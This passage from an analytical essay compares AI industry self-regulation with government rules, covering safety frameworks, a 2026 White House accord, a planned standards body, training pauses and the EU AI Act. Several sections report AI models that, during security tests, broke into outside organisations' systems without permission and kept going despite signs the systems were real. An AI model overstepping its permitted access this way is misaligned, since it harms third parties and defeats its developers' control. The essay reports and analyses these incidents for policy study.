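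The reply is a strong objection to blaming the law for the loss of a third of all apps. It is a weaker objection to the 32% estimate, which comes from the fall in new apps, though Google had also made its review of new apps stricter. The law clearly had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had gone out of business, but its results don't suggest a loss close to a third of the market.

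### Counting false alarms

Researchers tend to study preventive rules that people suspect of doing harm, so these cases do not show that such rules usually do more harm than good. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and an earlier volume (2001) collect cases of the opposite kind. In most of them, officials had a warning and did nothing for years. A British factory inspector, for example, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999.

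*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the 2013 volume, covers the other error, regulating a risk that turns out not to be real. It draws on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), for which Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find rules that critics had described as false alarms. They judged that only four of the 88 they found were false alarms. In many of the other cases, they thought that the risk was real or that the evidence was still unsettled.

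In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a rare paralysing illness in some of them. In 1977, the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but Congress required a warning label instead. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the tumours didn't apply to humans, and the label was dropped in 2000.

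The number of false alarms depends on the standard for calling a risk real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria and classified many highly uncertain risks as real without evidence of actual harm. If uncertain cases don't count as false alarms, a rule against a harmless product won't be counted as one until someone proves the product harmless, which may never happen. The standard that puts the burden of proof on developers therefore also puts it on critics of a rule.

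The 88 rules in the review are ones that somebody had publicly accused of being mistaken, so four out of 88 isn't the error rate of precautionary regulation. The sample leaves out rules that prevented something useful without anyone noticing, as well as rules that everyone accepts were justified. The review does show that many of the critics' favourite examples are poor ones.

The case studies of ignored warnings have a related problem, because their editors chose them with hindsight. Suppose officials receive 1,000 early warnings about new products, and 50 turn out to be right. A historian who studies only the 50 disasters will find a warning before each one and may conclude that officials should have listened. But an official who receives a new warning knows only that about 5% of such warnings are right. By the earlier formula, a 5% chance of harm justifies a restriction only if a missed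 harm is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. To learn how seriously to take warnings about AI, someone would have to record all the warnings as people make them and later check which were right.

The harm a false alarm does depends largely on whether people can reverse their response to it. In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers combine genes from different organisms, because they worried about accidentally creating a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated danger. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory.

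The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as experiments continued without causing the feared harm. As far as anyone can tell, the fears were mostly unfounded, but the pause delayed research by only months, and the field grew into an industry. The scientists had advantages that AI developers lack. Few laboratories could do the work, hardly anyone was making money from it yet, and a public funder could withdraw grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

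### Which conditions hold for AI?

Self-restraint seems to have worked better where outsiders could inspect the work, someone could punish a breach, and one member's failure would hurt the others (shared fate).

| | Independent inspection | Penalties | Shared fate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Yes, by the institute and the government | Strong | Strong | Probably safer plants |
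| Responsible Care before 2005 | No general requirement | Weak | Some, through the industry's reputation | Fewer accidents, but no reduction in pollution |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes, by certifiers | Weak | Some | No measurable further improvement |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Weak, because much of it fell to Boeing's staff | Strong on paper, but late | Weak | Two crashes |
| Recombinant DNA | Some, by local committees and the funder | Moderate, through grants | Strong, since one accident could bring restrictions on all | No known harm |

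Nobody can say how much each condition contributes, because there are so few cases and the conditions often occur together. The 2005 change to Responsible Care is the closest thing to a test of inspection alone, and the result was disappointing. Brokers and electricity companies have industry bodies that can fine their members, so penalties don't have to come directly from a government agency.

Frontier AI has some independent inspection, such as METR's review of Anthropic, but that review depended on the company's agreement. An inspector from the nuclear institute doesn't need a new invitation from each plant. AI also has the FAA's problem that many of the people who could check systems properly work for the companies that build them. The nuclear industry partly solves this by borrowing inspectors from other utilities. AI companies could do the same, but they would be showing their most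 valuable secrets to direct competitors.

Penalties for AI developers are weak. A developer that breaks its own safety framework mainly risks bad publicity unless a law makes the promise enforceable, and no industry body can stop it from training or selling a model. The US government can act forcefully, as its restrictions on Fable 5 showed, but a penalty deters companies best when they know beforehand what will trigger it. Peach Bottom's owners, for example, had years of specific warnings before the commission shut the plant down.

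The condition of shared fate holds in part. A catastrophe caused by one AI developer could lead governments to restrict all of them, so each has some reason to care how the others behave. But unlike nuclear power companies, AI companies compete fiercely, and a minor scandal at one may send its customers to another. Shared fate should therefore give them more reason to prevent a disaster that would close the whole industry than to prevent scattered harms such as fraud. The results for Responsible Care suggest a similar split. AI companies will probably work hard voluntarily to prevent the theft of their models, because they bear much of the loss, but they have less reason to prevent harm to strangers.

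Reversibility matters to both sides of the dispute, because some AI rules and releases are harder to undo than others. A rule that delays a release until the developer finishes certain tests is easy to lift, much like the pause in recombinant DNA research. A rule that discourages people from starting companies is harder to undo, because some of those who gave up won't come back when it ends. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, much as the FAA could ground the 737 MAX, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Asilomar's method of relaxing the rules as evidence comes in can still work for downloadable models, but the evidence has to come before the release.

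## Have AI companies kept to their own safety rules?

The leading AI companies have mostly kept the safety promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a policy. Their record is weaker on promises that would require them to reveal more or work more slowly. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most demanding one, to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their work for weeks, although no law required it.

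### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other leading developer had a safety framework. It has rewritten the policy several times, but the basic method has stayed much the same. For biological and chemical weapons, it works roughly like this:

1. *A threshold.* Anthropic names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. Here it is the ability to give significant help to people with only basic scientific training who want to make a known type of weapon.
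2. *A test.* Before release, staff and outside experts look for the ability, for example by comparing how well people do on related tasks with and without the model.
3. *A safeguard.* If the model has the ability, or the tests can't rule it out, Anthropic adds filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model.
4. *A decision.* The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence and the safeguards are good enough.

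When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, so it added the protections as a precaution.

Nobody outside the company has to agree to the decision in the last step. Anthropic can also change the policy with its board's approval. About a week before it released Opus 4, it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to the systems that run its models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, noticed and publicised the change. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it is very hard to protect anything from the people who work on it. But a rule doesn't restrain a company much if the company can relax it just before it would apply.

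OpenAI's April 2025 framework explicitly lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that the risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. This exception keeps OpenAI from losing ground to less careful rivals, but it also means that the least careful company can lead others to weaken their rules.

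### Promises to governments

In July 2023, executives from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, signed voluntary guidelines at the White House, Fox Business' *Can AI companies be trusted to self-regulate under White House rules?* reported. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers before release, protect them from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. A critic in Tech Policy Press' *How to avoid repeating the self regulatory fallacy with AI* predicted that without penalties or a watchdog, the promises would amount to "nothing more than a handshake agreement".

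Two years later, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had kept its promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored the companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only slightly above half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

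These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company with excellent security gets zero if it describes none of it in public, and there are sensible reasons to keep those details from would-be thieves. The 17% therefore shows that the public had almost no way to find out whether most companies had kept this promise, but not that they left their models unprotected. A company can also score well by describing a practice that it carries out badly.

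The next set of promises was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

Most of the best-known companies had published safety frameworks by the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. But xAI published only a draft, which it promised to finish within three months and finished after about six. Some other signatories published nothing by the deadline.

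Publishing a framework is easier than following it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promise it made in Seoul to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It had labelled the early version experimental, and the two sides could disagree partly because nobody had settled whether an experimental version counts as a release.

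Wildeford still thinks voluntary promises are a better starting point than critics allow, because they let companies try out a practice before a legislature makes it compulsory. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and some of these later became federal rules. But he doubts there will be enough time to repeat this process for AI, as it took decades in aviation. He adds that a company can drop a promise whenever it likes. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a more complicated world.

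### The promise to stop alone

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, it dropped that promise and split the policy into what it plans to do on its own and stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It would still consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

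Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going. The race models partly support him, since a careful company that drops out may let a careless one win. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company most, which is also when the argument about competitors is most tempting. As far as outsiders know, the old rule never clearly required Anthropic to stop, so nobody can say whether the company would have.

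In exchange, the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that readers can check it against. It has replaced a promise about a hypothetical emergency with smaller ones that it must meet several times a year.

In his November essay, Amodei describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful systems first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He gives no threshold or test for this, so the decision would depend entirely on what the company's leaders believed at the time.

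Independent ratings were already low before the rewrite. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known call for a pause in 2023, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies got Ds. None of the eight got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. Because the institute favours a pause, it may well have chosen demanding criteria, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades.

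### Models that left their tests

Most of the frameworks' rules concern what a company must do before it releases a model. The frameworks barely covered the damage a model could do while its developers were still testing it, which happened with several models in the summer of 2026.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission during security tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident. In September, *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had got into three companies' systems.

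Anthropic examined its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The models gave too little weight to signs that the systems were real, and carried on. Anthropic judged their behaviour reckless and misaligned, but found no attempt to hide it.

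The companies tested for dangerous hacking abilities, as they had promised, and found them, but failed to contain them during the tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing its cases and publishing an assessment that reflects badly on its models, though outsiders don't know how many smaller incidents companies have not disclosed.

OpenAI's case looks worse. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report that staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the report, executives called for faster testing, and the models didn't get adequate security checks. If that is accurate, people inside the company had foreseen the danger, and the company's process let their managers overrule them.

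OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the attack, based on a California law against computer intrusion. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't defend itself by pointing out that its models acted on their own. A court ruling on that question would matter well beyond this case, because any developer whose agents break into a computer system could use the same defence.

### The accord of September 2026

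The White House accord came after these disclosures. President Trump signed it on 29 September, along with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign the accord.

The text is only 308 words long, according to Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026). Mascellino describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

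1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering other people's systems.
2. *An internal team.* Employees check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. *An outside auditor.* An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
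4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer would have applied to the summer's incidents, since it covers training and names unintended hacking. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord leaves open whether the four steps will later become law.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out, and no date by which the controls must be in place. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". But Rugaber and colleagues reported for the Associated Press on 10 October that the administration had yet to explain how the arrangement would work, and that the companies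 were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). One company could hire an auditor for a week to read documents about a single model, another could give its auditor three months of access to staff and internal data, and both could say they had complied. Earlier that month, Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies' decisions need to serve the public interest. An auditor's report on a company's own controls doesn't establish that they do.

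Other critics wanted legal force behind the promises. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. He was especially worried about speed, because the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued instead that the accord could work with binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

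*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president defended the administration's approach by saying that the government preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump also argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused them. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argued from unpredictability, saying that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the ideas for legislation in an earlier House report on AI.

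Johnson has a point, because a detailed law based on that report might now be regulating the wrong things. Trump's point about complexity is harder to reconcile with the accord, which relies on outside auditors in its third layer. Their audits will be of little use unless outsiders can examine the models, and if outsiders can, so could auditors who answer to the government. The agencies he named mainly pursue people who commit crimes with AI, rather than checking whether developers skipped safeguards.

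Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. It could in principle do the same with a company that announces an independent audit and never holds one. The accord might then have some legal force, but only if the commission decided to use its powers.

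Not all supporters of the accord think it is sufficient. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. The chemical industry's experience suggests some caution about the outside auditors, because certification without penalties had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. However, six companies are easier to watch than hundreds of chemical firms, and a board committee that receives bad news in writing will find it harder to deny later that it knew.

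### A standards body without a regulator

The accord gives auditors no common standard to apply, one of the gaps that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want to fill. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

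Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the companies originally wanted the government involved. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, the White House considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea.

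The three companies are therefore going ahead without government oversight. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李 lists its planned tasks:

- support outside testing of models before companies deploy them;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
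- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

If SAFA does these things well, it could answer part of Wheeler's criticism, because a company would no longer decide alone what an audit has to include. But in late September a working group was still discussing who should lead SAFA and whether it should test models itself. A US Commerce Department centre already does some of this testing, and the group hadn't decided how to divide the work or what the terms of membership would be.

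Membership may be the hardest part. Brokers who deal with the public in the United States generally have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. AI companies don't have to join SAFA. Its planners don't expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of openly available models in the first round, although the standards could cover their models later if those models become capable enough. If SAFA covers only the three companies that most want it, it will leave out those most likely to need outside pressure.

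Smaller rivals have the opposite worry, that SAFA will set rules only its founders can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs limits but objects to who writes them. A related difficulty is that few people understand frontier models well enough to set standards for them, and many of those who do already work with the companies in some way. The candidates for science adviser, for example, include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

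Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. A person who worked with the forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes create a new body in response to public worries without solving the problem. SAFA's planners want it to be able to do more than the forum, including taking part directly in testing.

### Pauses, delays and outside evaluators

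Several decisions in the second half of 2026 are better evidence of restraint than any signature, because they cost the companies time.

| When | What the company did | What led to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks | Its models had attacked Hugging Face |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
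| 28 September | OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model | Safety concerns |
| 30 November | Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI also changed its practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, it reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This covers the stage at which the summer's incidents happened.

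The companies showed restraint by pausing, but that isn't quite the same as keeping a rule. OpenAI paused training twice, both times after incidents, when it also faced angry officials and a damaged reputation. Outsiders couldn't have predicted from a published threshold when it would stop or resume. Neither pause lasted longer than two weeks. Still, a company that cared only about its lead would have found reasons to keep training, and there are now four counterexamples to the claim that AI companies never slow down voluntarily.

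Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of the four because the company didn't wait for an accident. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

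That is about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The effect is probably this small because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and its rivals continue all their work. The exact figure deserves little trust, because it comes from a model of AI progress by a group whose earlier forecasts have assumed very fast progress. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about fifteen for a six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by six weeks. The delay may do more good by giving Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, which Amodei said was its purpose. Six weeks of that work could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

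Outside evaluators are the other new form of restraint. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access much like an employee's. He writes that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and had begun working with such evaluators by November. He also says the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That is a generous reading, since an auditor could satisfy the accord by checking a company's controls once a year, without seeing much of its daily work.

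Using this kind of access in its reviews of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's August risk report had understated how much its research had sped up. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its own estimate, the company announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

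Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic let critics review its assessment, they disagreed with it publicly, and the company then declared that it had crossed its own line. Supporters of self-regulation hope the system will work roughly this way. But Anthropic's initial self-assessment was the more convenient one for the company, and the METR staff who questioned it had read internal evidence that other readers of the August report couldn't see.

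## How have government rules for AI coped with surprise?

A surprise can affect a government's rule in three ways. Officials may be able to adapt the rule through procedures it already contains, they may have to suspend or rewrite it, or the surprise may fall outside its scope. The European Union's AI Act is the best case to study because it is the broadest AI law in force in any large economy and several surprises have already tested it.

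### A law built around uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by what people use them for:

- *Prohibited uses* include scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them unfairly because of the score.
- *High-risk uses* include choosing job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets credit.
- *Uses that require openness* include chatbots, which must tell people they are talking to a machine.
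- *Other uses*, such as spam filters, carry no special duties.

Most of the requirements apply to high-risk systems. Before selling one, a company has to assess and reduce its risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, make sure people can oversee it, and test its accuracy and security. The company then needs a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most stand-alone systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, the company does this check itself, so even the leading example of preventive regulation leaves a lot of the inspection to companies.

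The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. A program that ranks applicants has an obvious purpose when a company sells it, whereas users decide whether ChatGPT ranks applicants, writes a poem or explains a diagnosis. National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but they left most of the details for later.

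In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the models behind products like ChatGPT. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed codes of conduct instead, which they called mandatory self-regulation. The compromise in December gave general-purpose models a separate set of rules. The AI Act's original categories had proved largely irrelevant to the biggest development in the field, but legislators could still add these rules because the Act was a draft. If the EU had passed it in early 2022, they would have had to start again with an amendment.

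Under the compromise, every developer of general-purpose models must document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, notes that the Act states these four duties in broad terms. A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. Companies that don't sign it, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must show that they comply in some other way. Because a code is easier to revise than a law, this part of the Act should be easier to adapt than the rest.

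China reacted to the same surprise with a narrower rule. It already had separate regulations for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and its measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data were accurate, but the regulator softened the final version, so companies only have to take effective steps to improve the data. They must also put influential public chatbots through a security assessment, which covers political content as well as safety. By July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China can change its rules quickly, partly because the regulator doesn't need a parliament's consent. But the 2023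 measures apply only to services that companies offer to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that escapes from a developer's internal tests.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The EU needed a way to decide which general-purpose models count as the most capable. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb is

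operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters it would need 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above.

The count misses much of what makes a model capable, such as better training data, longer computation before the model answers, and training on the output of a stronger model (distillation). If training has kept getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer can now match the leading models of 2023 while staying far below the threshold. That alone may not matter much, because those models caused no catastrophe. A small model that falls below the threshold but is unusually good at one dangerous task, such as designing pathogens, is more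 worrying.

The Act contains several ways to correct such mistakes. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other measures such as benchmarks, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object, normally within three months. The Commission can also add a single model below the threshold to the group, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model isn't dangerous enough to belong in the group.

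The threshold was still 10²⁵ in CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026. Epoch's public data listed about eighteen models above it at that time. This rule can clearly be adapted, and much faster than most laws. But the power to designate a dangerous small model is useful only if officials discover that the model is dangerous.

### The postponement

Most of the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise the companies. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for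 AI supervision was, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates. They leave the Act in this state in December 2026:

| Rule | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Original bans, such as the one on social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
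| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | In force since August 2026 for new systems and 2 December for older ones |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

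The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, which has its own safety law. However, legislators rejected the Commission's proposal to let companies skip registering a system in a high-risk field if they decide for themselves that it isn't high-risk.

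Supporters of the delay argued that a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. In 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Euronews (2026) reports a broader industry complaint that the Act makes companies spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on engineers. The Omnibus presents the changes as a way to simplify compliance without reducing protection.

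That last claim is hard to accept while the delay lasts. Job applicants and borrowers will wait another 16 months for protections that legislators had agreed in 2024. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital amendments as a rollback of rights. The delay will also let more systems escape the rules after it ends. Cooley explains that if a company lawfully sells a type of high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change significantly.

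Legislators had to change the timetable for the high-risk rules before the rules had ever applied, because standards bodies and national governments missed deadlines they had known about for years. No leap in AI's abilities forced the change. This is better evidence that preventive regulation needs a lot of preparation than that AI moves too fast for law.

The Commission first proposed to link the start date to the readiness of the standards, with December 2027 as the deadline, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The final law sets a fixed date instead, which is easier for companies to plan around. But if the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice.

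The Omnibus also tightened the law in response to a surprise. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images from its Grok tool spread on the platform. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it used the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms, because the AI Act had no ban that covered such images. Legislators had added one to the AI Act by July.

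This ban may stay useful for longer than the 10²⁵ threshold because it doesn't depend on how a system is built. It covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them, unless the provider has taken reasonable precautions. What counts as reasonable depends partly on the state of the art, so the standard can rise as safeguards improve. Legislators fixed this gap in the Act within months, but only because an amending law was already going through Parliament.

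### Attacks from inside the laboratory

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August. From that date its AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

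The office had few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The research group Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office nevertheless moved quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler represents model developers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative before August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's attacks,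 covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

It is less clear whether the Act covers these attacks. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of models that escape from testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. The main difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Its drafters expected most of the danger to begin when a model was released. The European Commission takes a broader view. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*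 (2026), lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models have to address, and mentions AI "acting outside human control".

The duty to report incidents has the same weakness. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that the duty might not cover a similar incident in future. One of the two models in the attack was already available to the public. If both had been unreleased, OpenAI would have had a stronger case that the exemption for testing applied.

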